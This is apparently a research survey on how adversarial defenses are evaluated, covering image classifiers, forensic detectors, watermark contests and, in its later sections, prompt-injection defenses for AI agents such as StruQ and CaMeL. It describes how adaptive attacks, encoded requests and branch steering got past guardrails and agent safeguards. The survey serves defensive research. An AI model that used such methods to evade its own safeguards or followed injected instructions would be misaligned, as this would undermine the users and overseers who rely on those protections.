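RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks and shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on such submissions and received too few. For the top three CIFAR-10 models in 2021, additional attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points. The models' owners ran those attacks, so this is weaker evidence than if outsiders had tried and failed. The small drops still suggest that a standard attack package works well on variants of adversarial training, which held most of the top places.

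### Testing the attack with a planted weakness

When an attack fails, the tester needs to know whether the attack could have found a weakness if there was one. The guidelines had suggested trying new attacks on deliberately broken models. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a test that runs on the defense itself.

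The tester takes one image and makes many slightly changed copies, most of them well inside the permitted bound and at least one exactly on its edge. The tester then replaces only the last layer of the defended network, training the new layer to separate the copies on the edge from those inside. The original image counts as inside, so each copy on the edge is an adversarial example, a permitted change that alters the label. The tester runs the owners' original attack on this modified network and repeats the procedure for other images. An attack that finds an adversarial example less than 95 percent of the time fails the test.

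Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, some of which were also in the 2020 study. For eleven of them, the defenders' own attacks failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defenses, and the test led Zimmermann and colleagues to break the other two.

One of the two defenses had a reported accuracy of 60.15 percent, but its developers' attack found the planted weakness only 4 percent of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network changing during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted weakness every time, and accuracy on the real defense fell to 1 percent or less. The other defense was a detector, which its developers had tested with an attack that did not target it. An attack on both the classifier and the detector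 reduced accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluation aimed it away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't catch this mistake because the modified network labels every original image correctly. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random changes succeeded more than 75 percent of the time.

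Four of the attacks that later broke these defenses also failed the test, probably because even stronger attacks exist. Passing is therefore necessary for a trustworthy evaluation but not sufficient. A failed test is still useful, because it lets a reader reject a claim of robustness without first breaking the defense.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Much of this effort goes into attacks that criminals may never use. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that real attackers mostly guess and use simple tricks. The group, which included researchers at Meta and the security company Norton, pointed out that a deployed model is usually one part of a larger system that attackers cannot inspect. A spammer on Facebook, for example, may learn only much later, or never, whether a filter acted on a post.

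Apruzzese and colleagues also argued that security is a matter of cost. They quoted the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common, rather than computing an adversarial example. Academic research had a different focus. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 89 percent tested only neural networks and 63 percent focused on computer vision. Apruzzese and colleagues wanted threat models to cover the whole system and include the attacker's costs.

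Under the 2019 guidelines, the right test depends on the claim. A company that says its filter makes spamming more expensive should measure what spammers have to spend. Finding the worst a self-driving car's vision system could do requires the strongest attack available, even if no criminal would bother with it. The guidelines acknowledge that small pixel changes don't represent real threats well, but say that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too.

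I think the objection gives companies a good reason to put other problems first. But it does not excuse the broken defenses, because their developers had claimed they would withstand attackers with full knowledge of the model. The effort needed for an attack has also changed since 2022. One attack by the AI agents in *Claudini* succeeded every time against a language model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier automated attack succeeded 82 percent of the time.

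### Do reviewers and conferences enforce the standard?

There seems to be no direct study of how often reviewers reject defense papers for lacking a good adaptive test, but published papers give some indication. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defenses against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading conferences. About 58 percent considered an adaptive attacker; the share was 67 percent at security conferences and 55 percent at AI conferences.

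The same study's introduction says that researchers "almost never" test these defenses against adaptive attackers. Its own count contradicts this, but about four in ten papers still passed review without considering an adaptive attacker. Three-quarters of the papers date from 2023 or later, well after the 2020 study, so the standard was not new to the field. Considering an adaptive attacker also does not ensure an adequate evaluation, as the thirteen broken defenses showed.

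*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that defense research is discouraged because a defense paper must show that the defense survives adaptive evaluation, while an attack paper often needs to show only one new failure. The 15 surveys for which a ratio could be calculated cited on average 2.15 times as many attack papers as defense papers. The ratio varied from 0.3 to 5.1 and partly reflects what the survey writers chose to cite. Adaptive evaluation does burden defense researchers, but the backdoor figures suggest that reviewers often don't insist on it.

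Conferences have done more to promote code sharing. For its 2026 security symposium, USENIX, a computing association, accepts a paper only after checking that the submitted code and data are openly available, unless the authors explain what they left out. IEEE S&P, another leading security conference, only "strongly encouraged" authors to share theirs in 2026. About 80 percent of the backdoor papers came with code. Shared code makes outside tests much easier but doesn't ensure that anyone runs them.

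Testing is also uneven in research on language models. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) found several published defenses whose developers had not tested them against adaptive attacks, and *Agentic AI Security* (2025) reported that most tests of defenses for AI agents were still static. But some recent defense papers treat adaptive attacks as the normal test. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the attacker is a second language model that reads each reply and revises its next prompt.

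A defense's owners still decide which adaptive attacks to report. *APEX* (2026), which presents a defense for AI agents, tried one automated attack that did little better than the original attacks on the model it used. The paper discloses that it left this attack out of its reported adaptive tests because the attack put too little pressure on the defense, and it says a broader evaluation would need stronger attacks. This is more candid than most of the early papers, but readers still cannot tell how the defense would fare against an attacker who kept looking for a stronger attack.

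A stronger attack would not expose every error either. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, which filter requests before they reach a language model. Some attackers encode a harmful request to disguise it. When one guardrail received the encoded text, as it would in real use, it blocked 28 to 30 requests out of 100. When the test program gave it the original, unencoded request, it blocked 98. Even careful testers could have made this error, because the standard program stored only one version of each request, and anyone who copied the program faithfully also copied the error. Zhang and colleagues found the same flaw in four other published test programs.

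## How have image forensics and watermarking combined attack and defense?

Researchers in image forensics and watermarking have faced deliberate attackers since at least 2000, more than a decade before Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. In image forensics, investigators use traces in the picture alone to work out how it was made and whether it was altered. In watermarking, the owner of a picture or song adds a faint mark that software can later detect. Several researchers who built detectors for such traces and marks also published ways to remove them, and some then found new traces that the removal had left.

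### The traces that detectors measure

Most forensic detectors rely on regularities that cameras and editing software leave in the pixel values. When someone doubles the width of a photograph, for example, the software typically keeps the old columns of pixels and fills each new column with the average of its two neighbors. Every second pixel in a row is then predictable from the pixels beside it. Rotating or rescaling part of a picture, known as resampling, leaves a similar pattern.

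JPEG compression leaves a different trace. The software splits the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block by 64 coefficients, which record how strongly the brightness varies at different scales. It divides each coefficient y by a step size q and stores the nearest whole number. When someone opens the file, the software multiplies back:

ŷ = q × round(y / q)

If q is 10, a coefficient of 23.7 comes back as 20. The coefficients of a decompressed picture therefore cluster at multiples of q, with gaps in between, even if someone later saves the picture in an uncompressed format.

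Each camera sensor has a fingerprint because small manufacturing differences make some cells respond slightly more strongly to light than others. To find it, an investigator subtracts a smoothed copy of each picture from the original and averages what remains over many pictures from one camera. The contents of the pictures mostly cancel out, leaving the fingerprint, which the investigator can compare with the noise in a disputed picture.

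Image generators also leave traces, but these change with the technology. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator, enlarge small internal representations into full pictures, which leaves regular patterns at fine scales. Some GANs also never produce very dark or very bright regions. *The Tug-of-War Between Deepfake Generation and Detection* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports that these artifacts are absent from the output of diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise step by step. Detectors built for GAN pictures therefore work poorly on pictures from the newer generators. Detectors also tend to lag behind generators because developers need fakes to train them on.

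### Hiding the traces

Kirchner and Böhme (2007) showed how to resize and rotate pictures without leaving the repeating pattern. The study of how to remove or fake forensic traces became known as counter-forensics.

In *Counter-Forensics*, Böhme and Kirchner (2012) describe a method they developed to hide rotations and enlargements from a detector. The method splits a picture into fine detail and everything else. For the detail, it computes each new pixel from a slightly random position, with smaller shifts near sharp edges, where people would notice them. It passes the rest through a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood. The detector had caught nearly all ordinary rotations and enlargements. It caught only 10 to 20 percent of those made with this method, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unaltered pictures.

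They suspected that the method left new traces. Kirchner and Jessica Fridrich, a forensics researcher at Binghamton University, had published a detector for median filtering in 2010. But as of 2012, he and Böhme knew of no one who had tested such detectors against the complete hiding method.

Another of their attacks left a clearer trace. Most sensors record only one color at each pixel, and the camera computes the other two from nearby pixels. This creates a pattern that editing disturbs. Kirchner and Böhme restored the pattern in 1,000 altered pictures and fooled the detector every time. But the restored pictures tended to score as more authentic than genuine ones, probably because real cameras process the picture further after filling in the colors. An investigator could treat an unusually high score as suspicious.

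In theory, there is a test that would settle whether a forgery is detectable. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the pictures an attacker wants to imitate, and P₁ that of the disguised forgeries. Böhme and Kirchner measure the difference between them by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P₀, P₁) = Σ P₀(I) × log( P₀(I) / P₁(I) )

The sum runs over all possible pictures I. If D is zero, the two distributions are identical and no detector can do better than guessing. But nobody knows the true distribution of natural photographs, so nobody can compute D. Attack researchers instead test their methods against existing detectors. This is a static test with the roles reversed, so one new detector can refute the claim that a forgery is undetectable.

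### The exchange over JPEG compression

This happened to a method from the University of Maryland, which Stamm, Tjoa and colleagues (2010) described in *Anti-forensics of JPEG compression*. They filled the gaps between the clusters of coefficients by estimating the smooth curve that the coefficients would have followed without compression, then adding random noise to spread each cluster along it. In a test on 244 pictures, a leading detector recognized the earlier compression in only 4 percent of those saved at quality 90, 7 percent at quality 70 and 18 percent at quality 50. Böhme and Kirchner noted that the Maryland group had not reported how often the detector flagged pictures that had never been compressed, so some of the few remaining detections may have been false alarms.

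Böhme took the detecting side in *Countering Counter-Forensics* (Lai and Böhme, 2011), which challenged the claim that the method was statistically undetectable. Li, Luo and Huang (2012) found that the added noise destroys statistical correlations in the picture, probably because the Maryland group had modeled each of the 64 kinds of coefficient separately. Each kind looked natural on its own, but coefficients in a real photograph are also related to one another.

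*JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* presents the next attack, which accounts for these replies. The method smooths the block edges and adapts the noise to each part of the picture. It defeated existing detectors of JPEG compression and detectors of earlier attempts to hide it. This result is stronger than the 2010 one, but it too covers only the detectors available at the time.

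### Copied camera fingerprints

Fridrich and her colleagues introduced the camera fingerprint and warned in the same paper that someone might fake one. In 2007, Kirchner, Böhme and two colleagues did so by removing the fingerprint from pictures taken with a Canon S70 and inserting that of a Canon S45. The detector then matched the pictures to the S45. The fakes' scores were distributed slightly differently from those of real S45 pictures, but an investigator with only a few pictures would have struggled to notice.

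The attackers had test shots from the cameras. A forger without access to the victim's camera can estimate the fingerprint from published photographs instead. Quiring and Kirchner (2015), in *Fragile Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification*, write this attack as:

J′ = [ J + α × J × K̂ ]

J is the forger's own picture, K̂ the estimated fingerprint and α its strength. The square brackets stand for rounding to whole pixel values.

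Fridrich and colleagues responded with the triangle test. A fingerprint estimated from published photographs also contains a little of each photograph's own noise, so a picture forged with it resembles those photographs slightly more than two pictures from the same camera normally resemble each other. The victim can look for this excess by comparing the forgery with every photograph they have published. The test becomes less reliable as the forger uses more photographs, because each one contributes a smaller share of the estimate.

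Quiring and Kirchner considered a camera owner who has published only JPEG pictures but can still take uncompressed ones. JPEG compression destroys part of the camera's fingerprint in the published pictures, so a forger can't copy that part from them. If someone presents a picture as an uncompressed one from the camera, the owner can check whether it contains that part. This works only if the owner has never published an uncompressed picture.

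By this time Kirchner was also at Binghamton University. In 2018 he, Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan, another of the fingerprint's inventors, wrote a paper on detecting manipulated images. The Binghamton publication list that includes it also covers hiding messages in pictures and detecting hidden messages. *Digital Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics* (Stamm, 2012), a doctoral thesis at Maryland, covers both attack and defense. In 2010 another group, led by Gang Cao, published both an attack on detectors of contrast enhancement and a detector for median filtering.

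A laboratory that works on both attacks and defenses doesn't have to rebuild its own detector before attacking it, but it still has a reason to be lenient with its own methods. The published objections to the Maryland group's JPEG method came from researchers elsewhere.

### The SDMI challenge and the legal threat

Commercial owners of a protection technology have more to lose from a published attack. The Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry consortium, wanted devices to reject pirated songs. In September 2000 it invited the public to break six technologies, four of which were watermarks. For each watermark, entrants received one song with and without the mark, and a different song with the mark only. They had to make the mark in the second song undetectable without changing how the song sounded. They could submit attempts to an online checker, but they had no description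 of the watermarks and only about three weeks.

A team from Princeton and Rice universities, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, defeated all four watermarks according to SDMI's own checker. *Reading Between the Lines*, by Craver, McGregor and colleagues, explains how. For one watermark, they compared the marked and unmarked versions of the song and found a changing pattern of faint echoes. They used this clue to search patent records and found a description of what appeared to be the same scheme. They pointed out that a real pirate would have had more information than SDMI gave its entrants, and no deadline.

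People disagreed about whether the attacks had damaged the sound too much. The team could not confirm its analysis of a fifth technology because the checker for it never worked, and SDMI supplied no music to study for the sixth.

SDMI offered a small payment to successful entrants who agreed to keep their findings secret. The team turned it down so that it could publish, and planned to present its paper at a workshop in April 2001. In the *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter* of April 9, Matthew Oppenheim, a lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America and SDMI's secretary, urged Felten to withdraw the paper and have the workshop's copies destroyed. He wrote that one of the watermarks was already in commercial use. He argued that the contest's terms allowed entrants to attack the sample files but not to disclose what they learned, so publishing could expose them to action under the Digital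 Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that restricts technology and information for getting around copy protection.

Felten (2001) read a statement at the workshop in place of the paper. The researchers and USENIX then asked a federal court to confirm their right to publish. The recording industry promised not to sue over a presentation at USENIX's security symposium that August, and the team presented the paper there. IT World Canada reported that Felten called it a partial victory.

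The court dismissed the case in November, after the government stated that the law did not apply to scientists studying such technologies. In *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), a press release from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Felten said the team would have preferred an enforceable ruling. The threat had delayed the paper by about four months, and future researchers could rely only on assurances from the industry and the government.

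### The BOWS and BOSS contests

Academic watermarking researchers ran contests for a different purpose. Piva and Barni (2007), in *The first BOWS Contest (Break Our Watermarking System)*, explain that they wanted to learn what attacks people would try and how hard it would be to succeed, not to prove that a watermark was good.

From December 2005 to March 2006, entrants tried to remove an unknown watermark from three pictures. An online checker reported whether the mark was still there and how much the picture had changed. It measured the change by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR):

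PSNR = 10 × log₁₀( 255² / average squared pixel error )

A higher value means less damage. Entries needed at least 30 decibels, equivalent to a root-mean-square error of about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255. The entry with the highest average quality won.

*How we broke the BOWS watermark* (Craver, Atakli and Yu, 2007) describes the winning approach. The winners used the checker to work out where the watermark was before seriously trying to remove it, and found that noise spikes could confuse the detector. *Design and Analysis of the First BOWS Contest* (Barni, 2007) reports that the most successful method across the whole contest was the sensitivity attack, in which the attacker finds a picture at the border between "marked" and "unmarked" and observes which small changes alter the result. Black-box attackers later used the same idea against image classifiers.

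The organizers then revealed the watermarking algorithm and kept the contest open for three more months. The best entry in this phase reached about 58 decibels, a root-mean-square error of only 0.3, while the second-best was 18 decibels behind. The extra time may have helped as much as the disclosure.

According to the Signal Processing Society, the second contest, BOWS-2, ran from July 2007 to April 2008. *Broken Arrows* describes the design of the contest's new watermark. The watermark proved very robust in the first round, and its designers strengthened it against the worst attack they had seen. Later rounds, in which entrants could study many pictures marked with the same secret key, exposed security flaws. A watermark that protects one picture well may therefore be unsuitable for a company that marks millions of pictures with one key.

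The BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System) contest applied the idea to hidden messages. Entrants had to identify which pictures contained messages embedded by HUGO, a hiding method with a published design. In *Breaking HUGO*, the winners, Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues (2011), describe their work in chronological order to show the whole effort. Nine years later, Tramèr and colleagues described their attacks on machine learning defenses in a similar way.

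The contest's picture collection, BOSSbase, also became the standard test for new hiding methods. *Toss that BOSSbase, alice!* warns that designers may have tuned their methods so closely to this collection that the methods work badly on other pictures. The organizers of ALASKA, a later contest, cited the same problem as a reason to use larger, more varied collections.

### AI-generated pictures

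In 2012, Böhme and Kirchner found it "somewhat reassuring" that nobody had published an attack on forensic detectors based on machine learning. Nicholas Carlini and the forensics researcher Hany Farid attacked such detectors in a joint paper in 2020. In 2023, Hou, Guo and colleagues combined adversarial examples with counter-forensics in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*.

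An ordinary adversarial example often fools only the detector it was made for. Hou and colleagues instead adjusted the brightness, blur and noise of fake faces to make them statistically closer to real photographs. They measured the remaining difference with a quantity that, unlike D, a computer can estimate from samples. They tested the attack on six detectors, four based on pixels and two on frequencies, using four face datasets, and it worked with both white-box and black-box access. The measure still depends on which features a network extracts from the pictures, so a detector that uses other features might find a difference.

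A generator's developer adds a watermark on purpose, so defenders do not need to find accidental traces. Interest in watermarks has revived since the EU and China adopted rules requiring AI-generated content to be identifiable. A contest at NeurIPS 2024 tested how well watermarks survive deliberate removal, with one track for attackers who knew the watermarking method and another for attackers who did not.

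*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) describes a separate attack for each track. When the winners knew the watermarking method, they adapted their attack to it and then corrected the colors to preserve image quality. When they didn't know the method, they grouped the images by visible or frequency artifacts and reworked each group with an image generator, using different settings for each. They could still adapt their attack to a secret method because the watermarks left these artifacts in the images.

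### Differences from adversarial machine learning

Forensics researchers use "robustness" for reliability after ordinary processing, such as compression, and "security" for resistance to people who hide traces on purpose. Robust accuracy in machine learning is closer to security in this sense. Böhme and Kirchner observed in 2012 that most forensics papers tested only robustness, usually by lowering the JPEG quality. They asked researchers to attack their own schemes and publish the results, and pointed to research on watermarking and hidden messages, where such evaluations had become standard in the 2000s. In their guidelines seven years later, Carlini and colleagues asked machine learning defenders to do the same.

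Machine learning researchers did more than early counter-forensics researchers to make results comparable. They agreed on common bounds for how much an attack could change an input, and they built public rankings such as RobustBench. Early counter-forensics tests used widely different images, detectors and measures of quality. The Maryland group's first JPEG paper reported PSNR, a measure of image quality, for only one image, and a follow-up on hiding block edges didn't report it at all.

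The two fields also treat secrecy differently. BOWS entrants could query a watermark of unknown design, while most of the image-classifier defenses in the 2018 and 2020 studies faced white-box attackers. A watermark's owner can legitimately keep a key secret, so black-box tests are more realistic for watermarks. But Böhme and Kirchner argued that investigators can't rely on secret forensic methods, because evidence in a public trial has to withstand scrutiny by independent experts, who would learn how the methods work.

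## Which papers have had attackers and defenders as co-authors?

Some joint papers break existing defenses, but few of the people who designed those defenses are co-authors. In other joint papers, attack researchers help build a new defense. That defense is then partly their own work, so someone else has to test it.

### Carlini and Farid on fake pictures

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked a detector of AI-generated pictures that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues had just published. The detector was an ordinary image classifier trained on 720,000 pictures, half real and half from a single generator. It also recognized pictures from ten other generators, and blurring or JPEG compression barely affected it. Before this attack, Farid had helped develop a way to spot fake videos of world leaders from the leaders' mannerisms.

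Such a detector gives each picture a score, and the user chooses a threshold above which a picture counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more real pictures. The ROC curve plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real pictures flagged, for every threshold. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the chance that a random fake scores higher than a random real picture. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has an AUC of 0.5. A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rate fakes as more genuine than real pictures.

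With white-box access, Carlini and Farid reduced the detector's AUC from about 0.95 to 0.0005 by changing each pixel by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Changing only 1 percent of the pixels by that step made the detector classify half of the fakes as real. The first version of their attack made even smaller changes, but saving the images as ordinary files erased them.

In the black-box setting, the attacker knows what kind of detector is in use but has no access to it. Carlini and Farid trained a simpler detector, with an AUC of only 0.85, and made adversarial examples against it. Those examples lowered the AUC of Wang's detector from 0.96 to 0.22. This was their weakest attack but the most realistic, since a social network would probably keep its detector private.

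They withheld their code to make the attacks harder to reuse, "however marginally". That also made the results harder to check, although the paper describes the attacks in enough detail for a specialist to write similar ones.

None of the detector's designers co-wrote the paper, but Carlini and Farid thank three of them, including Wang, for discussions and help with running the detector. They also thank Joel Frank, first author of the paper on a second detector they attacked. This help made it less likely that they had tested a badly rebuilt copy, but the paper does not record whether the designers agreed with its conclusions.

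The detector was about ten times more sensitive to small changes than a standard ImageNet classifier. When Carlini and Farid averaged the changes that fooled it, they saw a regular pattern aligned with the 8 × 8 blocks of JPEG compression. They suspected that the detector had partly learned a JPEG artifact in its training pictures, but had not confirmed this. The idea may have come from Farid, the forensics expert, but the paper does not say who did what.

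They also discussed whether the forger or the defender has the advantage. A forger who can adapt to a detector already in use has the advantage for the first hours or days, which may be all that matters on social media. But a fact-checker who examines old news photographs years later will probably know the forger's methods. A forger may not need an adversarial example. If a detector catches 90 percent of fakes, someone who only wants a convincing profile picture can upload different fakes until one gets through, which takes ten attempts on average.

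### Who wrote the 2019 guidelines?

Nine people wrote the 2019 guidelines, including three whose defenses had already failed and the two who had done the most to break those defenses.

| Designer | Defense | Who broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot | Defensive distillation | Carlini, with Wagner |
| Goodfellow | Thermometer encoding | Athalye and Carlini, with Wagner |
| Goodfellow and Kurakin | Adversarial logit pairing | Athalye, with Engstrom and Ilyas |

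All three pairings are correct, although the attack that broke adversarial logit pairing applies only to the released models. Papernot had also tried to repair distillation with a later variant, which dealt with numerical instabilities in the original, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

The authors included both attackers and defenders. Goodfellow and Kurakin had developed standard attacks, and Wieland Brendel had helped to break a defense. Mądry and Tsipras had designed a defense that survived. Papernot had worked on both attack and defense. His own defense had relied on gradient masking, and in 2017 he and his colleagues showed that an attacker can get around gradient masking by querying the model.

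Carlini and colleagues ordered their names by how much each person contributed to the text. Carlini comes first, Athalye second and Papernot third, while Goodfellow is seventh and Kurakin last. The attack researchers therefore did the largest share of the writing, but one can't tell from the order who proposed which piece of advice.

The group may have been easy to assemble because Carlini, Papernot, Goodfellow and Kurakin all worked at Google Brain, and Athalye, Mądry and Tsipras were all at MIT. The guidelines also didn't test any particular defense, so none of the authors had a current result to protect.

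The attack researchers used the guidelines to correct a misunderstanding of their work. Carlini and Wagner's study of ten detectors included an attacker who didn't know a detector was present, but only to show how weak some detectors were. The guidelines state that both regret not making this clear and that researchers should not cite the study to justify such weak tests.

### Owners among the attackers in 2025

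*The Attacker Moves Second* comes closest to a joint paper in which someone helped break their own defense. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve defenses for language models, and at least two of the fourteen authors had a connection to one of those defenses.

The clearest connection is to *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a defense against prompt injection. Prompt injections work partly because applications normally send a language model their instructions and any outside data as one piece of text. *StruQ* separates the two with reserved markers and filters those markers out of the data. It also trains the model on examples with commands planted in the data, so that the model learns to ignore them. Database programmers had solved a similar problem, SQL injection, by sending commands and data separately.

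StruQ was itself a joint paper. Its four authors included Wagner, who had worked on three of the main studies that broke image defenses, and Chawin Sitawarin, who later co-wrote the 2025 study. The four tested their defense more severely than many other defenders had tested theirs. Manual attacks succeeded less than 2 percent of the time, but a gradient-based attack succeeded 58 percent of the time, down from 97 percent without the defense. They wrote that StruQ was "not yet fully secure".

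The 2025 attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, but Sitawarin's inside knowledge probably contributed little to that result. According to the paper's contributions section, Nasr designed and ran this attack, which trains a language model by trial and error to write better injections. Sitawarin developed a different attack, which searches for good injections by repeatedly rewriting earlier ones.

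Sitawarin's attack did break Meta SecAlign, a later defense by Chen, Wagner and two others. The study also criticizes several papers for using fixed sets of known attacks, including one on Jatmo, another defense Sitawarin had co-designed. So at least one author was willing to criticize his own earlier tests and attack his former co-authors' newer work.

Sander Schulhoff's connection is looser, because he is cited for explaining a defense, not for inventing it. In prompt sandwiching, an application repeats the user's request after the outside data so that the model keeps following it. The study cites Schulhoff's online guide to the technique, and Nasr and colleagues list his affiliation at the USENIX conference as LearnPrompting, which published the guide. He also helped to test the defense, since he and Michael Ilie organized the contest in which people attacked it by hand, many of them successfully.

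Most of the other owners had no part in the study. Its ethics statement mentions contacting the companies whose models the contest used, but not the designers of the twelve defenses. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the owners of every defense they studied. Model Armor, a Google product, is a partial exception because six of the study's authors worked at Google, though they do not say whether any of them had worked on Model Armor.

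Five of the study's authors, including Carlini and Tramèr, had recently helped design a defense called CaMeL, but it was not among the twelve defenses they attacked. Those twelve relied on prompts, extra training, filters or hidden checks, while CaMeL changes the structure of the whole system. There may have been a good reason to leave it out, but as a result the group never published the same kind of attack on its own defense.

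### Certified robustness from diffusion models

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had already improved a certified defense for image classifiers, called denoised smoothing, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). Two of their co-authors, Mingjie Sun and Zico Kolter, had helped to design the defense in 2020, and Kolter had co-written the 2019 proof behind it with Jeremy Cohen and Elan Rosenfeld. Well-known attack researchers rarely improve a defense together with some of the people who designed it.

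The defense starts with randomized smoothing. Instead of classifying an image x once, the defender adds random noise to many copies of it and takes a vote:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + δ) = c, where δ is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the ordinary classifier and σ sets the amount of noise. If the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no change with a Euclidean length below R can alter the result of the vote:

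R = (σ / 2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, R is about 0.64. In practice the defender estimates the probabilities from a sample, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes the vote close and R small. In denoised smoothing, the defender therefore removes the noise from each copy before classifying it. Sun, Kolter and their colleagues had trained models specially for this. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model that others had trained to generate images, since such models learn by removing noise. They only had to find the stage of the diffusion process that matched the amount of noise, and they wrote that the method needed no new technical ideas.

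They cleaned each copy in one step. The usual procedure of many small steps produces sharper pictures but adds false details that can make the classifier label the image as a different object.

On ImageNet they certified 71 percent accuracy for changes with a Euclidean length of up to 0.5, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. The best earlier method reached 57 percent, and the original denoised smoothing reached 33 percent. The 0.5 bound is very small. An attacker who spreads a change of that length evenly over a 224 × 224 color image moves each value by about a third of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. For changes of length up to 3, certified accuracy fell to 13 percent, worse than several earlier methods. Certifying each ImageNet image also required 10,000 noisy copies of it.

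Independent attacks matter less here than for other defenses because the guarantee rests on a proof. Outsiders can still test how useful the method is and what happens beyond the certified bound. The original paper evaluated only classification, and *Beyond Classification* (2025) added other tasks, more noise levels and more attacks.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system that protects AI agents from prompt injection. Ten people wrote the paper, including Carlini and Tramèr. Three others in the group, Jamie Hayes, Chongyang Shi and Ilia Shumailov, also co-wrote a paper that year on defending Google's Gemini models against the same attacks.

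The design builds on an idea by the programmer Simon Willison, who proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to find some meeting notes and send a summary to a colleague. CaMeL handles such a request in three steps:

1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the notes, have them summarized, send the summary.
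2. A quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It can't use any tools, so a command hidden in the notes can't make it send an email.
3. A separate piece of software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from. It can block a step that breaks a security policy, such as sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to see it.

This gives the agent control-flow integrity, meaning that outside data can't add new actions to the plan. But an attacker who controls the notes can still influence the summary's content, and only the security policies limit the damage.

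### Who tested CaMeL afterwards?

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with CaMeL, is the most informative outside test of it. The attacker is a language model that rewrites an injection over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. CaMeL was the most effective of ten defenses overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary usefulness on four of the five models tested.

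This test was adaptive but not the hardest one possible, because the attacker didn't know which defense was in use. Better wording is also unlikely to defeat CaMeL, since the privileged model never reads the injection. A stronger test would look for mistakes in the policies, or for ways that outside data could reach the privileged model.

Ma and colleagues had a stake in three of the ten defenses, PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE, which some of them had helped design. They still reported unfavorable results for two of these. PIGuard, a filter, stopped every fixed attack on one model, but the adaptive attack succeeded 28 percent of the time. Against DRIFT on the same model, the success rate rose from 2.6 percent with fixed attacks to 6.4 percent with the adaptive one. Nasr and colleagues, none of whom had designed PIGuard, reached 71 percent against it. Their attacker could see the filter's confidence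 score and they used a different test setup, so the gap does not mean that PIGuard's designers went easy on it.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. CaMeL lowered the attack success rate from 17.5 to 2.5 percent, the lowest of any defense tested, but the agent completed only 27.5 percent of its tasks. With PromptArmor, another defense, 7.5 percent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90 percent of its tasks. All these figures are multiples of 2.5 percent, which suggests a test of about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than PromptArmor.

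CaMeL's own designers found the more serious weaknesses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Shumailov and Tramèr worked on this version with Papernot, who was first author on the defensive distillation paper. Because the privileged model can't see the screen, it has to plan for many possibilities. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in CaMeL's original test environment.

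Those branches allow an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Suppose the plan includes closing any cookie notice that appears. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, and an agent that clicks on it lands on the attacker's website. The agent has followed its plan, so control-flow integrity is intact, but the attacker has chosen the branch. Foerster and colleagues tried two safeguards, checking the page's code and asking a second model, and designed attacks to get around them.

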